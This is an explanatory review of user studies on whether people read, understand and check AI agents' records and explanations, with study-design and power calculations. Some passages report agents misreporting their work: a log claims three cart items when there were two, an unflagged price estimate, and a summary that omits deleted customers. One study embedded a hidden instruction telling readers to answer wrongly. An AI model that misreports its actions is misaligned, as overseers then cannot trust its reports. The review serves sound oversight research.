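The consequential steps are 4, 6, 9 and 10. The manager had step 4 in view for 12 seconds and step 9 for 14 seconds (8 before switching to the mail program and 6 after), and never opened steps 6 and 10. The average is

time per consequential step = (12 + 0 + 14 + 0) / 4 = 6.5 seconds

If the researcher forgets to subtract the three minutes in the mail program, step 9 appears to get 194 seconds, and the average rises to 51.5 seconds. Even the correct average doesn't show that the manager spent no time on the installed package or the weekly task, so the results should also include the time for each step.

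Coverage is the share of the record that the user inspected. If the record contains 60 commands, and steps 3, 4, 7 and 9 account for 15, 2, 14 and 1 of them, then

coverage = (15 + 2 + 14 + 1) / 60 = 53%

Most of this comes from removing duplicates and drawing a chart. If the four consequential steps took ten commands in total, the manager displayed only three of them (30%). A manager who opened only the six routine entries would have displayed 50 of the 60 commands (83%) but none of the consequential ones.

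The three minutes in the mail program are also ambiguous. The manager may have been answering unrelated messages, or may have opened the sent summary and compared it with the timeline, which would be the best evidence in the session that the manager used the explanation. It is therefore safer to report time away separately than to discard it as idle, and to check a screen recording for what the manager was doing.

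### How long people spend on explanations

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) planned the experiment in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* as a study of trust and assumed that participants would read the explanations. When the data suggested otherwise, they analyzed how long people had spent on them. The 283 participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, they saw data such as grades and debts, made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. One group got no explanation. The others were shown which data had influenced the AI, through highlighting, a bar chart or a text description.

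Participants took a median of 5.9 seconds to make their final choice. The mean was 13.2 seconds because some people occasionally took several minutes. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. These times run from the appearance of the AI's suggestion to the final choice, so they include thinking and clicking as well as reading. The median also seems to include the 72 people who had no explanation to read.

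Some participants saw an explanation with a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of them didn't follow it. This was a harsh test of attention because it used the easiest case in the set. Every participant had first chosen the correct answer and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to keep reading. A few may also have read the instruction and taken it for a mistake.

Agreement with the AI also mattered in the other cases, where participants took about half as long (54%) over their final choice when the AI agreed with their first one as when it disagreed. They took 1.9 times as long with highlighting as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart and 4.0 times as long with the text. The text also takes longest to read, so the extra time doesn't show that people found it more interesting.

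People who took longer over their first choice also took longer over the final one, perhaps because they were less sure. Spillner and colleagues report that time on the final choice rose 26% for each doubling of time on the first, but their coefficient of 0.234 implies about 18% if both times were in natural logarithms. Experience with AI and knowledge of the subject had no significant effect on the time people took.

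Slower final choices were not more accurate. Those made in under two seconds were correct 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds. Reading the explanations probably didn't lower accuracy, since people take longer over difficult cases. Overall accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it. Participants could have reached about 73% by following the AI every time, so they may have gained more from the suggestions than from the explanations.

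The study also shows that a changed decision is not enough to tell whether someone used an explanation well. Participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer in 48% of cases where it was right and 34% where it was wrong. Text explanations made switching much more likely. Among people with no AI experience who saw the text, the rates were 76.7% when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so the text changed many of their minds but did little to help them tell good suggestions from bad ones.

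### When people choose not to look

Participants in that study couldn't choose whether to have the explanation on the screen. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) let people decide whether to see one. Participants acted as loan officers and made decisions about real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. An AI rated one of two borrowers as low risk and the other as high risk. Some participants got a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others got $1.00 if the loan was repaid.

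The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk ratings, but about 45% chose to see an explanation when they had the option. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to ask for the rating and less likely to ask for the explanation. *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper, reports that they were 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid explanations.

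Effort alone can't explain this gap, because looking at the explanation took the same effort whichever bonus people had. The avoidance was strongest when participants knew that the explanation might involve race and gender. When Chan replaced race and gender with arbitrary details, such as whether a borrower's phone number was odd or even, the gap almost disappeared. Chan interprets this as willful ignorance, since someone who doesn't know that the AI penalized a borrower for race or gender can follow its profitable advice with a clearer conscience.

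The explanations also affected decisions. When they showed that race and gender had raised the predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally, Altiorem reports. Before the experiment, Chan (2025) registered the choice to see an explanation as a main outcome in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, with a planned sample of 2,500. This makes it less likely that the measure was picked for its striking result.

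In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when fairness and profit did not conflict. They considered a loan that an AI had labeled high risk, perhaps because the borrower had been out of work for two years, and stated how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was the reason. Then they were told, for free, that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation worth more, because it could reveal that the AI had penalized a harmless gap. But the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the researcher walked them through this reasoning.

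Users of agents often have similar private knowledge. If the sales manager knows that customers without a postcode are the newest ones, an explanation of how the agent handled missing postcodes is especially valuable. The manager may not realize this, and may feel they know the customers too well to need to read it.

People may also skip explanations because they don't expect to understand them. *Explaining Away AI Insights*, from the Smith School of Business, describes an experiment in which 363 business students set the price of a rental property and got advice to raise or lower it. Only half asked for an explanation, and students were less likely to ask an AI adviser for one than a human adviser. The researchers suggest that people see AI advisers as more competent with data but less likely to give an explanation they can follow.

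### Exploring more without learning more

Designers sometimes respond to low usage by making explanations interactive. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (*Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, 2026) tested this approach at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology with 64 students in technical subjects. A simple AI model sorted data points into two classes using five features labeled A to E. Students had 30 minutes to work out which features mattered, using ten data points and counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual is a small change to a data point that would have made the model put it in the other class, such as a higher value of A.

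All students could generate as many sets of counterfactuals as they liked. In the fixed version, the settings for generating them never changed. In the randomized version, the software changed the settings each time, for example by ruling out changes to feature B. In the user-controlled version, students adjusted the settings themselves with sliders.

| Measure | Fixed | Randomized | User-controlled |
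|---|---|---|---|
| Data points selected plus sets generated | 62.6 | 98.6 | 124.1 |
| Seconds per data point | 64.7 | 114.1 | 51.8 |
| Objective understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |

Students with the sliders explored about twice as much as those with the fixed version, and students with the randomized version spent the longest on each data point. All three groups scored nearly the same on objective understanding, which was tested with questions such as which features affected the result and how the model would classify a new data point. The slider version would have looked the most successful from click logs alone, but its users were the most frustrated and rated their own understanding lowest.

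The result doesn't rule out that interaction can help. The model was simple and most students scored well, which left little room for improvement, and a sample of 64 could miss a modest effect. Kölmel and colleagues also deliberately gave everyone equivalent information, whereas clicking on an agent's timeline may well teach users something if it reveals a deletion they couldn't otherwise see. But when a new display increases clicks, researchers still have to test whether people know more.

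### Neglect or a sensible choice

Low usage may mean that people neglect information they need. Chan's experiments support this reading, since many participants passed up explanations that could have changed their decisions. But people may also skip explanations because they aren't worth the effort of reading. Sabouri and colleagues cite research by Vasconcelos and colleagues that treats checking as a trade-off, in which people accept an AI's output when the effort of checking it outweighs the benefit they expect.

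As a rough rule, reading an explanation is worthwhile if

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the run contains an error, q is the chance that reading the explanation would expose it, L is the time saved by catching it now, and c is the time it takes to read. Suppose the explanation takes two minutes to read, would expose half of all errors, and saves an hour of repairs each time it exposes one. If 5% of runs contain an error, the expected saving is 0.05 × 0.5 × 60 = 1.5 minutes, so it makes sense to skip the explanation. If 20% do, the saving is six minutes, and skipping is a mistake.

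In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified a language model's answers, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. The choice depended partly on the stakes and the perceived risk of error. One respondent quoted in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) said that having to check results "seems to defeat the purpose of AI". *Explainable AI for Daily Scenarios from End-Users’ Perspective* found that people don't naturally welcome explanations in everyday uses of AI, and discusses how designers can support people who choose to do without them.

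People may not check sources the way they say they do. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that only 1% of visits to results pages with an AI summary led to a click on one of its cited sources. This low rate doesn't necessarily show neglect, since many searches are trivial and the summary may have answered the question well enough.

People look much more often in some settings. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdict on factual claims or do more research, with two evidence documents a click away in the same window. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, the sources were links to other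 websites, and people clicked at least one only 22% to 28% of the time.

Easier access probably explains part of the difference, but the task also asked people to evaluate the AI's verdict, which gave them a reason to look at the evidence. Opening the evidence was not enough to prevent mistakes, since people still used the AI's verdict 36% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 73% when it was right.

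One way to distinguish neglect from sensible skipping is to see whether people read more when the risk is higher. Participants in Spillner and colleagues' study slowed down when the AI disagreed with them, which is a reasonable way to use limited attention. But disagreement can't alert people when they and the AI make the same mistake, and users of agents often have no answer of their own to compare with the result, so a summary that leaves out 12 customers looks like any other. A researcher could run some tasks with a visible warning sign, such as a drop in the customer count, and others without one. Sensible skippers should open the explanation more often when the count has dropped, particularly the entries for consequential steps.

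The researcher also needs to know whether skipping the explanation makes users miss errors. As with cross-checking, a fair way to test this is to require a random half of users to read it. If they catch no more errors than those who were free to skip it, skipping did no harm in those runs. If they catch more, the researcher can weigh the harm those additional errors would have done against the time spent reading.

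Finally, researchers can ask users to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes before they decide whether to read an explanation. Someone who guesses 5% when the real rate is 20% may be sensibly weighing the effort of reading against its benefit, but with a wrong estimate of the risk. People who rarely check have little chance of discovering that their estimate is wrong. Researchers can test whether the low estimate kept users from reading by telling them the real rate and seeing whether they open more explanations on the next run.

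## Whether users who understand a run find its errors

One reason to test whether users can recount a run is that those who can may also catch the agent's mistakes. A sales manager can object to the agent deleting 12 customers only if they know it happened. But many errors are harder to recognize than a deletion, and someone could describe a whole run correctly without noticing the mistake in it.

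The most direct test would score each person's account of a run, record which errors that person caught, and check whether the two are correlated. Wu and colleagues collected both scores in the Trace2Flow study, and both improved with the diagram, but that could happen even if the people who recounted the most steps were not the best at catching errors. Sabouri and colleagues asked spreadsheet users to explain what the agent had done and why, and logged the issues those users found. The study scored understanding by counting the coded segments in each explanation, which measures detail rather than the share of steps a person got right.

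Most of the other evidence is indirect. Researchers gave people different views of an agent's work, or different ways of reviewing it, and counted the errors they caught.

### Three studies of a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The agent's record lists the plan, describes each action, summarizes groups of actions and includes screenshots. Twelve employees of a large technology company took part in each study.

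In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, so they had to return to runs they had only partly watched. One of the nine finished attempts to put a pizza in an online cart failed, as did five of the ten to list a website's tuna appetizers and ten of the twelve to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

The errors were small, but they changed the results. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. In the failed pizza attempt, the log recorded three items in the cart when there were only two, and the participant read the log and believed it. If asked to recount the run, this participant would presumably have repeated the mistake.

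In the second study, participants came back to finished runs and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They could open the full record and also had one of three summaries. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation summary was a short text with links to screenshots. The specification was a checklist of requirements the answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

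| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 427 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 294 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 542 s |

The flowchart gave the clearest view of the agent's process, but people who had it caught the fewest errors. This is weak evidence against showing the process, because each summary came with its own three tasks, and the flowchart's may have been harder. The best and worst summaries were also only six judgments apart. People spent the most time on wrong answers when they had the specification, which could explain some of its lead.

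Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I could follow a similar process as it did." For them, knowing the steps was a reason to stop checking. But the process also helped some participants find errors. One noticed that the agent had never checked whether a review's author had a child, which the task required.

The third study tested a new interface that combined the checklist and the assumptions with the full record. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the new interface for four answers and a version of the original for the other four.

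Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues reported the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations. For two separate sets of scores, the usual approximation is

g = [(M₁ − M₂) / s] × [1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9)]

where M₁ and M₂ are the averages with the new and original interfaces, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of scores, and s is the standard deviation pooled across both sets. The second bracket corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. For example, participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the original. The pooled standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the difference is −41/62, or about −0.67. The correction reduces this to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

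| Measure | Original | New | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were correct | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when an error was caught | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, all answers (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when an error was missed (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface only because participants rejected fewer correct answers. The reported averages imply that they rejected two correct answers with the original interface and none with the new one, and caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each. The new interface may have helped people find errors faster, but they found no more of them, and they were more confident about the ones they missed.

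Even these conclusions are tentative. Three of the four intervals include zero, and the fourth almost does. The figures for caught and missed errors are also calculated as if every judgment were independent, although some people contributed more than one. Participants may have caught different errors with each interface, so the time saving could partly reflect easier errors.

The checklist's green check marks may be one reason for the extra confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly described as met got a green mark. Participants also tended to check easy things, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. However, they could use a browser, and many did the task themselves. This may have hidden a benefit that the interface would have in everyday use, when people are less willing to repeat the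 agent's work.

None of the three studies had participants recount the run, so we can't tell whether the people who missed errors knew the steps. The studies do show that people can accept a wrong result even with a detailed account of the process in front of them.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied runs so simple that almost anyone could have recounted them. In each of six tasks, a coding agent wrote one short Python function, and the participant had to run automatic checks before handing it in. The code was correct in two tasks. Two others had a visible failure, which made the checks fail and was pointed out in a comment, and the remaining two had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. The 36 participants all knew basic Python, and the instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality.

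Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but they handed in defective code in 43 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results (61%). In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high when they had left the defect in as when they had fixed it (4.12 and 4.30 in the first round of tasks, 3.94 and 4.22 in the second).

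Dissanayake and colleagues went through the messages, test runs and edits to work out where checking had broken down.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
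| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants checked something themselves in 65 of the 71 tasks, so an activity log would make them look careful in nearly all of them. Most failures came from which check they chose. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up members' charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example, telling the agent to "check" its code, or testing a canceled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

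Nine of 12 people fixed that defect, but only one fixed another, in which the code merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, and is weak evidence of how many errors people miss in general.

Programming skill seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that finding an error depends more on knowing the subject than on experience with agents.

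A recent failure may also make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only a hint that one success restores trust.

Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. None of the watch measures reliably distinguished fixed defects from missed ones. Across all participants, eyes rested on fewer points per minute in tasks where the participant fixed the defect. But the pattern was reversed among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other, so neither gaze result is a good basis for alerting users when they stop paying attention.

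Simpler measures did better. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they fixed the defect (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. But participants who found a defect then had to correct it and retest the code, so finding it caused at least some of the extra time.

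Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and these ratings were a better indicator of whether they had fixed a defect than their confidence was. The 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the one they fixed. However, they gave these ratings after the task, so finding a defect may have made them feel they had been more thorough.

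### Feeling better informed

The Atlas study shows that people can feel they understand a run much better without being given any more information. The 14 researchers rated the agent's decisions as much clearer in Atlas's tree display than in the ordinary log, although the log contained the same decisions. All of them preferred Atlas for understanding what the agent had decided and why, and felt more confident about choosing what to do next.

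Suh and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings of perceived understanding do not show that Atlas makes checking more accurate. Participants' comments give some reason to doubt that it does. Some considered the two interfaces about equally useful for judging whether findings addressed the research goal or whether two findings contradicted each other. These judgments are the part of the study closest to looking for errors.

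Atlas did expose at least one error. Six participants used it in their own work for about a week. One of them had concluded from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the dataset. Seeing the steps helped this person because the error was a failed step that was missing from the summary.

Surveys of developers also suggest that people can overrate their understanding when they rate it quickly. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 73.0% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they fully understood their agent's behavior, but almost half of those interviewed described only partial understanding or none. The interviewees may have been a different kind of user, and nobody tested either group's understanding, but describing an agent's behavior aloud may well make people notice what they don't know.

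Self-ratings sometimes match test scores. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, students said they understood their code less well when they had used the coding agent, and they also scored lower on questions about the code. Self-ratings and test scores also rose together in the Trace2Flow and AgentTrace studies. Average ratings can therefore indicate which of two tools leaves people knowing more. They are much less useful for telling whether a particular user has missed an error, because a user who misses an error doesn't know it.

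### After-Action Review

The best evidence that people can learn to find more of an agent's faults comes from a structured review. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted it from a debriefing method that the US Army devised in the 1970s to assess training exercises. A facilitator explains the rules and what the agent is trying to do. The reviewer then goes through the agent's decisions a few at a time, answering four questions about each group:

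- What should happen next?
- What did happen?
- Why did it happen that way?
- What changes would improve the agent's decisions?

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of this method on 65 people who had played strategy games but had never taken a course in AI. The participants watched an agent play and lose a custom game in StarCraft II. At two points, they examined a diagram of the agent's reasoning, which showed moves it had considered, the predicted result of each, and its estimated chance of winning.

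The diagrams contained ten faults. In one, the agent predicted that its opponent would have two units of a certain type in the next round, although the opponent had only one building that could produce them and each building makes one per round. All the faults had occurred naturally, but the researchers exaggerated those that were too subtle to see.

Everyone saw the same diagrams, predicted the agent's next move and then described what it had done. The 33 people in the review group also had to explain why the agent had made its decisions and say what they would change. They had to finish each row of a diagram before moving to another row, and could label the problems they found. The other 32 could search the diagrams however they liked.

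| | Without the review | With the review |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 6.3 | 13.2 |
| Recall of faults | 8.0% | 23.3% |
| Precision of fault reports | 11.6% | 17.9% |

Recall here is the share of the ten faults that a person found, with partial credit for an incomplete location or description. Precision is the credit earned divided by the number of problems reported. Both measures work like step recall and step precision, except that the answer key lists the agent's faults instead of its actions. The differences in recall (p < .0001) and precision (p = .046) are both significant. The gain in precision matters because people who simply reported more problems would usually find more faults but also raise more false alarms.

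Measured by recall, the review group found about three times as many faults. Khanna and colleagues describe the group as almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an average odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference if readers take it as a ratio of probabilities.

Both groups had to recount the agent's actions, so recounting can't explain this result. The benefit must come from something else in the review, such as asking why, proposing changes, working through the diagram row by row or adding labels. The review group also spent significantly more time on the task, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. The result is strong evidence that a structured review helps people find faults, but it doesn't show that remembering the steps helps.

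People who used the review still missed more than three quarters of the faults. Participants also knew from the start that the agent would lose and that their job was to find problems, a warning that a sales manager reading a tidy summary doesn't get.

The same reservation applies to other studies in which a better display helped people find problems. Yan and colleagues found that participants answered more questions correctly with VibeTrace than with the terminal log, but some of those questions asked where an error was or what had caused it, so participants knew there was one. In the AgentTrace study, people identified more risky actions with the new display, but the researchers had asked them to look for risks. These results suggest that a clear view of the steps helps people investigate a problem, but they don't show whether it helps people who haven't been told to look for one.

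### Why knowing every step may not be enough

Remembering the steps helps most when the error is a step the agent should never have taken. If the manager knows that the agent deleted customers without a postcode, or emailed the data to someone who shouldn't have it, they have little left to work out. Users can miss other kinds of error even when they know every step.

A user can list every step of a run correctly and still miss an error inside one of them. Suppose that when the agent reformatted the dates in the sales manager's spreadsheet, it swapped the day and the month, so that March 4 became April 3. A manager who lists all ten steps in the right order gets perfect recall and precision, even without noticing that the dates are wrong. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) gives a more serious example. An agent from Lovable, a service that builds apps, wrote an access control that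 "allows the people it should block". Nobody noticed, and it ended up in more than 170 apps. A user who described that step as "Added an access control" would have been correct. To catch the error, someone had to try to get in without permission.

The agent may also have failed to do something. A reference list includes only what happened, so users get no credit for noticing an omission. In most of the failed searches for tuna appetizers, the agent saw the heading of the site's appetizer section but didn't scroll down to the recipes. A participant in the third Magentic-UI study described "trusting the model is doing this complete search" without being able to check it. The specification display helped a little with this, and one participant ranked it first because it was the only display that showed what the agent had been unable to find.

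To spot an omission, users need their own idea of what should have happened. The After-Action Review first asks reviewers for this, before they see what the agent did. A manager who had written down "look up the missing postcodes" before reading the record would be more likely to notice that the agent never tried.

Finally, the error may be in the prompt itself, as in two of the Trace2Flow tasks. If the agent follows a faulty prompt faithfully, comparing the record with the prompt doesn't reveal the error, because the two agree. The user has to compare the result with what they wanted.

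The agent also makes assumptions about details that requests leave out. Aquarium tickets cost less for residents of Washington State, and Magentic-UI assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Only two of the 12 participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. Ticket prices also varied by day, and the three participants who noticed this wanted to calculate the savings in different ways, using the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. They could not have learned which calculation was right from any record of the agent's steps.

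## Designing and analyzing a complete study

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people learn more about the spreadsheet clean-up, and other runs like it, from a timeline with clickable entries than from the agent's final message. One group gets the timeline, another gets only the message, and both see the finished spreadsheet.

Before recruiting anyone, the researcher should write down which score is the main outcome, because a study like this can easily produce ten scores and some will look good by chance. Here the main outcome is step recall with the record closed, averaged over several runs. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (Brysbaert, 2019) describes simulated experiments with four groups of ten people and three real effects of equal size. At least one effect was significant in 71% of the simulations, but all three were significant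 in only 4%. Most teams running such a study would therefore have something to publish, but they would disagree about which effects mattered.

The choice of comparison display limits what the study can show. *HANSEL* (2026) compared an ordinary chat interface with interactive evidence for checking a web agent's answers. Both conditions included a step-by-step record, so the record alone couldn't explain a difference between them. In the spreadsheet study, the message leaves out steps that the timeline lists, so the result can't show whether a timeline works better than a plain list of the same steps.

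### The order of the measures

Every test tells people something about the run, so the tests that reveal the least should come first.

| When | Measure | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| Record still open | Did the agent complete the task as required? | Recounting the steps could expose an error |
| Record just closed | Account in the user's own words | It contains no hints |
| Next | Factual questions, one at a time, with no going back | They reveal which events matter |
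| Next | Ratings of understanding | Items about particular events contain hints |
| A day later | Account and questions about a run not yet tested | Earlier questions would have strengthened memory |
| At the very end | Search tasks with the record open | The record contains all the answers |

If ratings come after the questions, people who have just struggled with a quiz may rate their understanding lower than they would have in everyday use. A single general item, such as "How well do you know what the agent did?", doesn't reveal the quiz questions, so it could also come before the account.

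If speed matters, timing should stop when participants submit their answer, before they rate their confidence and explain themselves, as in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study. Times in their second study also included thinking aloud and typing explanations, so some of the time differences between summaries may reflect how much participants said and typed.

For the delayed test, each participant can watch four runs and take the immediate tests after only three of them, chosen at random. The next day's test covers the remaining run. This avoids the testing effect without an extra group, because nobody answers questions about the same run twice. Participants will still expect questions about the remaining run after being tested on others, so they may score higher on it than they would in ordinary use. They should not learn their scores until the second day is over.

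### A group that has to guess

The control group guesses the agent's steps without seeing the timeline or the message. Its members should get both the request and the result, because some steps, such as adding a chart to the file or putting the dates in one format, are visible in the result.

Suppose step recall averages 0.40 in this control group, whose members can only guess, 0.54 among people with the message, and 0.62 among people with the timeline. Without the control group, the timeline would seem to improve recall by only about 15% over the message. Subtracting the control group's average shows that the message raised recall by 14 percentage points and the timeline by 22, so people learned about 57% more from the timeline.

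The control group can be smaller than the others. If scores on one run have a standard deviation of 0.16, 30 people are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.06. The researcher should also report how many people in the control group guessed each step. If 29 out of 30 guess that the agent opened the file and one guesses that it deleted customers, recalling the deletion is far better evidence that someone followed the run than recalling that the file was opened.

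The baseline is probably a little too high because the control group has to guess, while the other groups are asked what they remember and may leave out steps they are unsure of.

### Recorded runs or live ones

Suh and colleagues had each participant submit two research goals and generated a run for each. Reviewing an answer to your own question is close to real use, but the runs varied widely in size (mean 170 items, standard deviation 78), mainly because the agent retrieved far more literature on some topics than on others. With 14 participants, one display could easily get the larger runs by chance. Scoring recall would also have required 28 reference lists, each checked by two people.

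If the agent runs live, users can also change the task. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants could edit the agent's plan, and the researchers adjusted the definition of a correct result to match. Some participants changed their goal after seeing the agent's first answer, so the researchers scored the two attempts separately.

Recorded runs avoid these problems, and one reference list works for all participants. In their later studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used recordings and asked participants to imagine that they had made the request and were returning to a finished task. But participants care less about a stranger's customers than about their own, and know less about them. A real sales manager might notice at once that a particular client was missing. A sensible compromise is to use recordings for the main comparison, then watch a few people use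 each display on their own work.

The study needs several recordings, some with errors and some without, because the results can depend heavily on one task, as they did in the Trace2Flow study. Each recording should also appear equally often with each display. Zhao and colleagues did this with only eight people. Four used AgentGUI first and four used the dashboard first, and two people saw each of the four recordings in each display.

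### The same people or different people

In a within-person design, each participant uses both displays, while in a between-person design, each uses only one. *HANSEL* and the studies by Yan and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Suh and colleagues are all within-person, with 8 to 20 participants each. Within-person designs are attractive because participants act as their own controls, as *Causality in Statistical Power* puts it. Someone with an excellent memory scores higher with both displays, so differences between people don't obscure the difference between displays.

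The problem is that participants can carry over what they learn from one display to the next, as in the AgentTrace test. Alternating the order of the displays may not correct for this here, because someone who has learned to look for deletions can easily find them in a timeline but can't find them in a message that leaves them out.

Medical researchers have faced the same choice. The *Study protocol of the multi-site randomised controlled REDALI-DEM trial* describes a trial of methods for helping people with dementia relearn everyday tasks. A within-person pilot with 12 people had found very large effects, but the researchers chose a between-person design for the main trial to avoid carry-over, even though it would require 160 people.

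For the spreadsheet study, a between-person design is better because the main measure is what people remember when they haven't been watching for particular events. Each participant still sees several runs, so only the first test is a surprise, and the researcher should report the first run separately. A within-person design suits tests in which participants can consult the record, since the questions already tell everyone what to look for, as long as each person sees different runs in the two displays.

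### How many people the study needs

Power is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level and express the difference in standard deviations. If step recall has a standard deviation of 0.16, the gap of 0.08 between the timeline and the message is half a standard deviation. *A Power Primer* (Cohen, 1992) lists 64 people per group as the sample needed to detect a difference of that size between two groups, compared with 26 per group for 0.8 standard deviations and 393 for 0.2.

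The within-person calculation uses a different standard deviation, that of each person's difference between the two displays. If d is the effect measured against the ordinary spread of scores, and r is the correlation between people's scores with the two displays, then Brysbaert gives the paired effect as

d_paired = d / √[2(1 − r)]

For the same gain of 0.08, the number of people needed depends heavily on r.

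| Correlation between the two scores | Paired effect | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 15 |

Recall of an agent's run is probably closer to a memory experiment than to a reaction-time task, so the last row is a risky basis for planning. In the replication data that Brysbaert analyzed, reaction times correlated at 0.8 or more, but the two sessions of one memory experiment produced correlations of 0.35 and 0.55.

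A study with 12 paired participants, like the AgentTrace study and the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, has 80% power only if the paired effect is at least about 0.9. If the true effect is 0.5, the chance of detecting it is about 35%. Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With 12 people, a paired t-test is significant only if the observed effect is at least 0.64, so every significant estimate of a true effect of 0.5 is too large.

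A pilot study is a poor basis for choosing the sample size because small studies give widely varying estimates of an effect. Brysbaert gives the example of studies of whether older adults know more words than younger ones, where samples of about 20 people found anything from a large advantage for the young (an effect size of −1.5) to an even larger one for the old (2.5). A pilot can still show whether people understand the questions.

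It is better to start from the smallest effect that would matter, which is one of the approaches Lakens's *Sample Size Justification* describes. Suppose the company would build the timeline only for a gain of at least half a step in ten, or 0.05. That is about 0.31 standard deviations, and detecting it takes roughly 160 people per group. A researcher who can't recruit that many should say so, and report the smallest observed effect that could be statistically significant, the expected width of the confidence interval, and the effects the study could detect at different levels of power.

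Testing each person on several runs reduces the number of people needed. If one person's scores on different runs correlate at 0.4, averaging three runs reduces the variance of scores across people to (1 + 2 × 0.4)/3, or 60% of the variance with one run. The gain of 0.08 is then about 0.65 standard deviations instead of 0.5, and 39 people per group are enough instead of 64. This assumes that the timeline helps equally on every run. The analysis must also account for which scores come from the same person and the same run, for example with a mixed-effects model, because the 117 scores from 39 people are not independent.

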